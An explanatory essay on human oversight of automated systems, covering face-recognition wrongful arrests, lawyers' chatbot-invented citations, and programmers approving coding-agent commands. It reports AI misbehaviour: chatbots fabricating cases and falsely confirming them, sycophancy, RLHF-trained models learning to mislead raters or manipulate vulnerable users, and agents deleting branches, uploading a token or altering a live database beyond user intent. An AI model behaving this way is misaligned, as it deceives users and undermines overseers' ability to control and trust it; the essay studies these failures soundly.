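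A side result fits this explanation. Participants scored 52 percent on non-Caucasian applicants and 48 percent on Caucasian applicants, although studies usually find that people have more trouble with faces of another ethnicity. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software may have found closer lookalikes for Caucasian applicants because it had more people to choose from.

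The number of false candidates also grows with the database. If it holds *N* photos of innocent people and the software wrongly declares a match in a fraction *f* of its comparisons, the expected number of innocent candidates is

$$N \times f$$

A phone compares one face with one stored face to unlock, so an error rate of one in a million is negligible. In a search of 10 million photos, the same rate produces about 10 innocent candidates. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about 11 people on the list. If he isn't in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, and the examiner is correct only if they pick nobody.

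People often pick someone even when the right person is not among the options. Kovera describes an experiment in which participants compared a person standing in front of them with ten photos. When the person was among the photos, 67 percent of participants chose correctly and 15 percent chose someone else. When the person was not, 38 percent chose someone. Suppose that police examiners did equally well and that the culprit was on the candidate list in half of 100 searches. They would pick the culprit about 33 times and an innocent person about 26 times. If the culprit was on only 10 of the 100 lists, they would pick him about 7 times and an innocent person about 36 times.

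Michigan's system was less selective than the one in the example. It was set up to fill its lists even when the resemblance was weak, so a list that included the thief could also contain 242 innocent people. The examiner testified that she usually looked at about the first 25 candidates if the probe image was good and about the first 150 if it was poor.

Algorithms have become much better at finding the right person. In a 2014 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which White and colleagues cite, leading algorithms searched 1.6 million mugshots and ranked a matching photo in the top ten for 80 to 97 percent of people. By 2023, according to King, the best algorithms were up to 99.99 percent accurate on 12 million mugshots under ideal conditions. But King knew of no large-scale test with faces as small as the Shinola thief's. Even a better algorithm can't find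 a culprit who is not in the database, and the innocent people it returns may look even more like him.

A 2019 NIST study that King cites found that false-match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the example, a rate ten times higher would produce 100 innocent candidates instead of 10. King's own research found higher rates for African Americans than for white people, and Williams, like the thief, is Black.

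### A line-up that repeated the search

A second check is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the first, but the line-up in Detroit could easily fail for the same reason as the search. The software had listed Williams because an old photo of him resembled the still from the video. At the line-up, the contractor compared the same still with a newer photo of him, so the resemblance that had misled the examiner could mislead her too.

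The way the police ran the line-up made this worse. Someone had chosen the other five people without using face recognition, so Williams was likely to be the closest match to the still. The lead detective, who knew which photo was the suspect's, stayed in the room. Kovera also notes that the contractor took seven minutes to choose, whereas accurate witnesses usually need only seconds. The delay is weaker evidence here, because the contractor was comparing pictures rather than recognising someone from memory.

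More importantly, the police had told the contractor that face recognition had already identified a suspect. To show how such information can influence an identification, Kovera cites a 1981 experiment in which Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine staged an act of vandalism during a lecture and later asked students to identify the vandal in a line-up. When the vandal was not in it, 78 percent of students whose instructions implied that he was there picked somebody, compared with 33 percent of those told that he might be absent. The contractor received the same caution, but only after she had learned of the match, and Kovera cites later research showing that the caution then works less well. The match gave her a reason to expect the thief among the photos, and automation bias may have strengthened that expectation because the match came from software.

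How much a piece of evidence should change the odds that a suspect is guilty depends on how much likelier it is for a guilty person than for an innocent one:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{guilty})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{innocent})}$$

In the list of 11 candidates that includes the culprit, the odds that a particular candidate is guilty are 1 to 10 before any other evidence. The percentages in the two middle columns of this table are assumptions chosen to show the effect.

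| Evidence against one candidate | If guilty | If innocent | Chance of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search alone | – | – | 9% |
| Witness picks the candidate, who would not resemble the culprit if innocent | 60% | 10% | 38% |
| Witness picks the candidate, who would resemble the culprit even if innocent | 60% | 50% | 11% |
| Phone records put the candidate near the store | 95% | 1% | 90% |

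A line-up based on a face-recognition search is like the third row and adds almost no evidence, but a judge who reads that a witness identified the suspect may well assume it is like the second row. Phone records are much stronger evidence, mainly because looking like the thief does not make someone more likely to have been near the store.

The supervisor's approval at the state police had a similar weakness. Someone who sees only the chosen pair of photos cannot find a better candidate or notice that the chosen one is missing from the second list. Requiring two people to verify a match, as European law does for some biometric systems, would help more if the second person had to search the whole list without knowing what the first chose. Even then, both would be looking at the same poor picture, and a close lookalike could fool them.

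### Detroit's new rules

Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and in June 2024 agreed to new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years. The agreement is attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) and is not an admission of liability. The most important rule bars police from arresting someone, or requesting a warrant, based only on a face-recognition lead and a line-up. They need other reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone data. They also need independent evidence against the suspect before they hold a photo line-up.

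Only people who saw the culprit in person may now view a line-up. The officer who runs it must not know which photo shows the suspect, must show the photos one at a time, and must not mention face recognition. Police may use face recognition only to search for suspects in serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, so the Shinola theft would not qualify. Detroit had already stopped using face recognition for nonviolent thefts more than three months before it arrested Williams, according to the complaint, but it did not make detectives apply the new policies to searches they had already done.

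The rules also address the warning signs that the state examiner ignored. Detroit's own examiners must reject unsuitable probe images and describe the flaws in any image they use. They must also report how many other photos of the candidate are in the database and when each was taken. A detective who read such a report on Williams would have learned that the database held a newer photo of him, and might have asked why the search had not returned it.

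Some of the other rules would have made little difference. A second examiner and a supervisor must now approve each lead, but the directive does not require the first examiner's choice to be hidden from them. Another rule bans the use of images derived from face recognition in line-ups. The detective in Williams's case had already used a different photo from the one the software returned, but this did not help because the man in it still resembled the thief. The requirement for independent evidence is much stronger because it does not depend on anyone's skill at comparing faces.

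The rule that blocks an arrest until a detective finds other evidence also does more than the warning on the original report. The detective disregarded that warning, much as the students in Skitka's study disregarded theirs. The rule is harder to ignore, particularly now that two commanding officers must approve the arrest in writing.

### Specialists and useful leads

Selecting examiners carefully could prevent many errors before a case reaches a detective. In White and colleagues' experiment, the specialists missed the applicant as often as everyone else did, but they were much less likely to pick the wrong person, which in police work is the error that puts an innocent person under suspicion. But only seven specialists took part, and they still got about three lists in ten wrong. The experiment cannot show whether training, feedback or natural ability made them better. White and colleagues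 recommend testing people's face matching before giving them this work, which would cost little.

Algorithms can also make good examiners better. In a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, combining one examiner's answers with those of the best algorithm then available gave a perfect score on the test, which neither achieved alone (described by one of the researchers in Route Fifty's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes*, 2018). The gain comes from using both judgements, so that one can make up for the other's mistakes. The Michigan examiner had the output of two algorithms, which disagreed about Williams. He might have been protected if she had counted that disagreement against the match.

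Even critics of the Detroit police accept that face recognition can be useful. King calls it a very powerful tool for generating leads, because nobody could look through 49 million photos by hand. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers at the ACLU, says in Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024) that police can follow such a lead with "old-fashioned police work" to see whether there is any reason to suspect the person.

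Older ways of identifying suspects are also unreliable. Kovera reports that in realistic field studies, witnesses identified the right person only 42 percent of the time when that person was in the line-up. Of the first 62 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction, eyewitnesses had misidentified 52. A face-recognition search might spare an innocent person by pointing police to someone else, but counts of wrongful arrests would not include such cases. This is a good argument for using the software to find suspects, but not for treating a match as proof.

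### Wrongful arrests that nobody counts

In May 2023, King counted five documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a false match, all of Black men. The total is now at least six, because King's count does not include Porcha Woodruff. Her wrongful arrest led Detroit to change its policies on line-ups and face recognition, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*.

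Several of these cases happened in Detroit, including that of Michael Oliver, whose lawsuit named the same detective as Williams's. The police chief at the time called the detective's work on the Williams case "sloppy". But the complaint also alleges that the detective had no training in how face recognition works, and that the department had no policy on it when it requested the search. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* states that every known wrongful arrest of this kind in Detroit resulted from a line-up based solely on a face-recognition lead, which suggests a problem with the procedure as well as the detective's work.

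The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than the known number, because a wrongly arrested person may never learn that face recognition was involved. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* (2020) noted that Williams was unusual in finding out. An ACLU brief (2024) in Woodruff's case cites a *Washington Post* investigation which found that police seldom disclose their use of the technology. Some people may also plead guilty to crimes they did not commit, which would make the error very hard to discover. Mayor told Insurance Journal that people charged after a face-recognition search and a line-up often face significant pressure to plead guilty.

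The known cases are also little help in estimating how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest, because that would require the number of searches and the number of arrests that followed them. Detroit's settlement should supply some of these figures for one city. It requires the police to audit every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which an arrest or a warrant followed a face-recognition lead, and to notify the prosecutor of any case that lacked independent evidence. Such an audit can find people who never knew that software had picked them out, whom a count of lawsuits would miss.

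## Lawyers who filed citations invented by chatbots

The Michigan examiner had to compare a poor image of a face with hundreds of lookalikes, which most people do badly. Checking whether a court decision exists is easier, because a lawyer can usually look it up in a legal database in under a minute. Yet courts keep finding that lawyers have cited decisions no court issued. The lawyers got them from chatbots, which run on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what should come next.

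### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs such claims. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline. He had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was "a super search engine".

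According to Judge Kevin Castel's June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer's first prompt told the chatbot to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, without asking whether it does. The reply supported this argument in general terms but cited no cases. The lawyer then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", and, in Castel's words, "the chatbot complied by making them up".

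One invented case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had the names of three real federal judges and a docket number and page reference that belonged to other cases. It also quoted earlier decisions, several of which did not exist. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish" and noted that the passenger's first name changed partway through, so anyone who read the opening passages closely should have become suspicious.

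Schwartz looked for *Varghese* but could not find it. He told the court he had explained such failures to himself by thinking, "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed." His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to that court. LoDuca read it for style but looked up none of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and Schwartz had trusted the chatbot, so LoDuca's signature added no check on whether the cases were real.

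Avianca's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they could not locate most of the cases, and in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them. The two lawyers handed in excerpts, six of them from cases that ChatGPT had invented. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. Like the line-up in Detroit, this check repeated the first error, because ChatGPT produced both answers by predicting plausible text.

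Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He fined them mainly for what they did after the warnings. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had confessed soon after Avianca's reply.

Schwartz's testimony is consistent with automation bias, but he had an obvious reason to present himself as deceived, and Castel found part of his account "highly dubious". Trust in the chatbot probably explains the first filing, since a lawyer gains nothing by knowingly citing fake cases when his opponent can look them up. Trust is a much weaker explanation for the excerpts he submitted in April, after both Avianca's lawyers and the court had failed to find the cases.

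### More than 2,000 decisions

The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity around *Mata* to deter other lawyers from doing the same. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that assumption naive. The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, often called *hallucinations*. It listed 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About 60 percent of the 2,334 cases date from 2026.

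Most of the people caught are not lawyers. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. In Britain, a separate collection by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed or suspected incidents that month. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, gives a provisional count in which 64 percent involved people without a lawyer and 18 percent involved lawyers or their teams. But the number of American entries involving lawyers has grown quickly in Vaquill AI's count, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

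The number of new cases may now be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and reports that Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. Some of the fall is probably due to delays in adding decisions to the database. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. If the quarterly figures go by the date of each decision, the database now contains roughly 1,630 issued before that day, so about 175 were added later. The figures for the latest quarters will probably grow as well.

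Charlotin thinks the total is small, "all things considered". That may be right, but nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, and the database includes only fabrications that a court noticed and wrote about.

Some recent cases involve people the legal system relies on to catch such errors. In July 2025 the federal judge Henry Wingate blocked a Mississippi law on diversity programmes with an order that named 11 plaintiffs who were never parties to the case. The order also cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record, and attributed phrases to the law that are not in it. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity on a draft, which went out without the usual review. Wingate's corrected version still cited a case that does not exist.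 In October 2026 an appeals court cancelled the later injunction and gave the case to another judge.

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of Wall Street's most prominent law firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for AI-generated errors in an emergency motion (Bloomberg Law, *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination*, 2026). The firm had AI policies and mandatory AI training, but its standard review missed the errors, which the opposing firm found (Bar and Bench, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*).

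A lawyer can also pick up an invented case from an ordinary internet search, without opening a chatbot. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, reports that a senior crown prosecutor in England cited an invented case to the High Court, and that the Guardian understood it came from an AI answer to such a search.

### Why inventions get past the reader

Before chatbots, a reader could judge an unfamiliar document partly by how it was written, because someone who formatted a reference correctly and summarized the judgment clearly had usually read it. A language model can do both for a case that does not exist. Legal references follow a rigid pattern of names, volume, court and year, so a model that has seen thousands of them can produce a well-formed new one as easily as it can repeat a real one. Unless the software looks the case up, it writes the reference without checking that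 the case exists.

A chatbot's tone gives little warning either, whereas a junior lawyer who is unsure of a case will often hesitate or add a note. In early 2025, Columbia Journalism Review tested eight AI search tools by giving them extracts from news articles and asking for the source. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, mostly without signalling any doubt. Those tools are now old, but users still can't tell which answers to check when right and wrong ones sound the same.

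The remaining option is to check everything. A chatbot can write a brief with 20 citations in a minute or two. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to open each decision and confirm that it supports the argument, checking all 20 takes three hours and 20 minutes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that double-checking can use up the time the tool saved.

The tempting compromise is a spot check, which works badly when errors are few. If each citation has an independent chance *f* of being false, a brief with *n* citations contains at least one false citation with probability

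$$1-(1-f)^n$$

With *f* at 5 percent and *n* at 20, that is 64 percent. If exactly one of the 20 is false, a lawyer who checks three at random has a 15 percent chance of finding it, and would have to check 18 for a 90 percent chance. Three clean results are barely reassuring:

| Share of citations that are false | Chance that a brief with 20 has at least one | Chance after three prove sound | Checking time per false citation found |
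|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 58% | 3.3 hours |
| 1% | 18% | 16% | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 2% | 1.7% | 167 hours |

The last column shows how more accurate models weaken the habit of checking. At an error rate of 5 percent, a careful lawyer finds about one false citation in every brief. If the rate falls to 0.1 percent, the lawyer has to read about a thousand decisions to find one, and the complacency and prevalence experiments suggest that few people would keep reading closely for that long.

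Real errors are not independent, however, and the calculation describes a brief from a fairly good tool better than it describes *Mata*. Schwartz's filing had so many invented citations that a spot check should have exposed it, and his own search for *Varghese* nearly did. If six of 20 citations are false, checking three at random finds at least one false citation 68 percent of the time.

### What users think the chatbot knows

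People also over-trust chatbots in controlled experiments. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared a model's confidence in its answers with people's confidence in the same answers. They calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. To measure people's confidence, they had participants read the model's answer and explanation and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The questions were multiple-choice and short-answer, and the models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

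People overestimated the accuracy of the answers when they read the models' ordinary explanations. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the models' internal probabilities were. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that the ordinary explanations left out, and designers could correct part of the over-trust by changing the output.

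The way a chatbot phrases its doubt also affects whether people accept its answers. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with first-person doubt, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, mainly because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal version ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

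These experiments controlled when the doubt appeared. Outside them, hedging helps only if a model hedges more when it is likely to be wrong. If a chatbot opened every answer with the same disclaimer, users would soon learn to skip it, as people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false.

People also rely on chatbots for problems they could work out themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

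People consulted the assistant on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, when the assistant was right, they were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one, and when it was wrong, they were about 15 points less accurate. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Using it also raised their confidence, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

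"Surrender" makes the behaviour sound more foolish than it was. The assistant raised scores by 25 points when it was right and lowered them by 15 when it was wrong, so by the formula used for mammograms, it helps on average as long as it is wrong on fewer than about 62 percent of the puzzles. Someone who wants a good score and has no time to think could reasonably copy most of its answers. In a legal brief, though, 19 sound citations do not make up for one invented citation, so a habit that helps across many small questions can be ruinous.

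Immediate feedback and payments for correct answers improved people's performance, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Lawyers have stronger incentives than people paid small sums to solve puzzles, but they get much worse feedback, since they may learn that a citation is false only when an opponent or a judge finds it.

Knowing about the problem offers limited protection. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and filed a brief with quotations that did not exist. The firm had trained more than 200 employees to use AI. When told of the error, the lawyer removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500.

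### Chatbots that agree with the user

Schwartz's first prompt asked for one side of an argument, and the chatbot supplied it. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they seem to want to hear. It is especially harmful when people use a chatbot to check a belief, because the chatbot is likely to confirm the belief whether or not it is true. Lawyers' normal questions invite sycophancy because an advocate is always looking for support for a position.

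Users tend to like sycophantic answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, sycophantic answers left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. Participants also rated these answers higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

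In another set of experiments, Rathje and colleagues (2025) had 3,285 people discuss political topics with chatbots that agreed with them or challenged them. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. If they had followed the usual advice to trust a source that seems fair, they would have trusted the chatbots that agreed with them.

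Both studies concern personal and political opinions, which cannot be looked up in a database the way a case can. A lawyer who learns that a chatbot invented a case will stop preferring that chatbot. Until then, the lawyer has the same reasons as anyone else to find an agreeable answer more convincing.

### When human ratings train the model

Sycophancy probably comes in part from the way companies train chatbots. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. The raters are overseers too, and both the errors they catch and the ones they miss affect what the chatbot learns.

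Suppose raters approve every correct answer and also a share *m* of the wrong ones. If a fraction *a* of the answers is correct, the approval rate is

$$a + (1-a)\,m$$

Training can raise the approval score a company sees either by making more answers correct, which increases *a*, or by making wrong answers more convincing, which increases *m*. If a model is right half the time, and raters accept all of its correct answers and 40 percent of its errors, they approve 70 percent of its answers. If its errors become harder to spot and raters accept 64 percent of them, approval rises to 82 percent, even though the model is still right only half the time.

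Wen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training with human feedback can make a language model's errors harder for people to detect. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each output was correct. People approved more of the models' outputs after the training, although the models had not improved at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. Without being instructed to mislead, the models had learned to invent or select supporting evidence and to write programs whose faults were harder to find.

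The short time limit made this result more likely, but the limit is realistic, since companies collect ratings in bulk and ordinary users judge an answer in seconds. The experiment now mainly demonstrates the mechanism, because its models were far weaker than current ones and companies have changed how they train models.

Later work found related effects with other kinds of feedback. In a study first released in late 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, so an average over all users would hardly have shown the problem.

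A commercial example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI said a new training signal, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later regretted the decision.

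Ratings can also discourage a model from admitting doubt. Zhou and colleagues (2024) examined the comparisons used in training and found that people were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Automatic tests can do the same, as Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only help. They propose taking away points for errors. With a penalty of

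$$\frac{t}{1-t}$$

for each wrong answer, a model gains on average by answering only when its chance of being right is above *t*. A threshold of 90 percent requires a penalty of nine points. An invented citation costs a lawyer far more than an admission that no case was found, so a test for legal tools should have a severe penalty.

Another remedy is to change what raters see. Liang and colleagues (2025) had simulated raters judge an answer only after seeing what would happen to a user who acted on it. Models trained this way helped real people reach their goals more than models trained on immediate ratings did. Companies also train models on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers, where a persuasive error earns no reward. A program could similarly use a database to check whether a cited case exists. Deciding whether the case supports the argument would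 still require judgement, which is subject to the limits of whoever makes it.

### Checking every citation

A case either exists or doesn't, so software can check all 20 citations in a brief as easily as three. Charlotin has built such a checker, and a database search would have caught *Varghese* at once. Automating the check is much better than asking a tired lawyer to look for a rare error, because the search works just as well after a thousand sound citations.

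Judges name invented cases when they reject them, so a hurried lawyer who searches for an invented name may find a real decision that mentions it and take this as proof that the case exists. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how Westlaw and Lexis represent these references. The safe test is to open the cited decision itself.

Opening the cited source also guards against errors that an existence check misses. A real case may not contain the quoted words, or may have decided something else. Chatbots can invent other material as well. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Only the trial record could have exposed the false testimony. As software filters out nonexistent cases, the remaining errors will tend to be those that take longest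 to check.

Links to sources reduce that time if they work. In Columbia Journalism Review's tests, more than half of the answers from two of the eight tools cited invented or broken web addresses. Legal research products avoid most of these errors by retrieving real documents from a database and then writing an answer based on them, but the answer can still misstate them.

The best-known test of such products is out of date. Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested leading legal research tools in 2024 and found errors in 17 to 33 percent of answers, as UNC Law Library notes. They counted an answer as an error if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, so most of these errors were not invented cases. In an October 2025 comparison by the testing company Vals AI, three legal products and ChatGPT scored between 74 and 78 percent on about 200 research questions, while lawyers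 working without AI scored 69 percent. The makers of Westlaw and Lexis did not take part. Models have improved considerably since then, but neither study shows how often today's products get a citation wrong.

The lawyers' score in that comparison shows that legal research had errors before chatbots. A firm that banned AI would still make errors, but it would probably eliminate confident accounts of cases that never happened, which lawyers rarely produced on their own.

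Courts have mostly responded with rules and penalties. One American state changed its rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. The federal appeals court that removed Wingate from the Mississippi case had considered a certification rule for AI use but declined to adopt one, according to Vaquill AI. A signature on a certificate proves little by itself, since LoDuca had signed his filing under penalty of perjury. If the certificate required lawyers to attach each decision and mark the relevant passage, it would be harder to sign without checking the citations.

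There is no good evidence that penalties have reduced the number of invented citations. Entries involving American lawyers rose steeply after *Mata*, but so did the use of chatbots, and without penalties the rise might have been steeper. Financial penalties are usually modest. Vaquill AI found a median of $3,000 in the 158 American lawyer cases with a dollar figure, although the largest exceeded $110,000. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, skipping the full check of a 20-citation brief saves $1,000, so a $3,000 penalty would outweigh the saving only if the chance of incurring it were above one in three. Embarrassment and the risk of suspension probably matter more. In June 2026, an appeals court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months.

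Penalties seem well designed to make lawyers own up to false citations. Several courts have written that they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the error promptly. But this limits the damage only after someone has noticed the false citation.

So far, the opposing side has often caught the errors, as it did with Avianca, Sullivan & Cromwell and the Mississippi order. Opponents are good checkers because they want to find errors and did not write the brief. This protection weakens if both sides leave their reading to a chatbot. In June 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reported that a judge had removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue it.

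## Programmers approving an AI agent's commands

Programmers who work with an *AI agent*, a system that carries out many steps towards a goal, often have no time to catch its mistakes, unlike a lawyer who can check a chatbot's citations until the filing deadline. The agent reads and edits files and runs commands on the programmer's own computer, and a command that deletes a database takes effect at once. Makers of coding agents therefore have them ask for permission before risky steps.

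In principle, approving commands suits a human overseer better than watching a road, because the programmer, like a robotaxi operator, answers specific questions. But the questions interrupt the programmer's other work, and the answer is nearly always yes.

### What the agent asks

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), in its original default mode it asked the programmer for permission before running a command, editing a file or reading a file outside the folder where it had started. The programmer could allow the action, refuse it, or tell the agent to stop asking about actions of that kind.

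Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log in which an agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, or tried to alter a live database. Each time, the model had taken more initiative than the user intended. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a deleted file or an exposed password can leave no trace in the finished code, so reviewing that code might not reveal such actions.

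Developers decide whether to approve an agent's commands dozens or hundreds of times a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A programmer in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complains that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

The prompts can also be hard to judge because they show the command but not its effect. A request to run a script, for example, includes the script's name but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble involving agents and files, and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt contained too little information. Some reports involved both.

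### Warnings people stop reading

Habituation to repeated warnings was a familiar problem before coding agents existed. Programmers now speak of *approval fatigue* when, after many routine requests, people stop examining them but keep approving them.

Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to more than 25 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome users clicked through 70 percent of warnings about a site's security certificate, and Firefox users clicked through 33 percent. By default, Firefox remembered sites the user had accepted, while Chrome warned again on later visits, so Chrome users saw more warnings they had already dismissed. The two browsers' warnings also looked different, so repetition may explain only part of the gap. People clicked through only 7 to 23 percent of malware and phishing warnings, which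 suggests that they had not stopped reading warnings altogether.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians whose software showed them reminders and drug alerts. Clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder they received during a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. But their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. The number of alerts and their lack of new information therefore seem to have mattered more than how long clinicians had been seeing them. If the same is true of permission prompts, changing how a prompt looks will help less than showing fewer, more informative prompts.

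### What a 97 percent approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93 percent in its earlier account. About 62 percent of users have at some time bypassed the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

A high approval rate can come from careful review as well as from carelessness. If 3 requests in 100 should be refused, a perfect overseer approves 97 percent. If only 1 in 1,000 should be refused, a perfect overseer approves 99.9 percent, barely less than the 100 percent approved by someone who never reads the prompts.

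Anthropic also points out that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. But programmers may reject a plan because it solves the wrong problem rather than because it is dangerous. When Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers why they intervene in an agent's work, 65 percent said that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54 percent that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34 percent named a risky or destructive command. So although the rejections are good evidence that people pay attention to plans, they do little to show that people would notice a danger in one.

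### One dangerous command per session

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study concerned permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

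The testers refused the command 143 times, or in 13.6 percent of cases. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model, the *classifier*, allows or blocks each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that the classifier alone stopped 800 commands and people alone stopped 6. The other figures in this table follow by subtraction.

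| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding the human check to the classifier would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising detection from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a person spends five seconds on each request. At the testers' detection rate, people would have to spend more than 240 hours reading about 175,000 requests to stop one dangerous command the classifier had missed.

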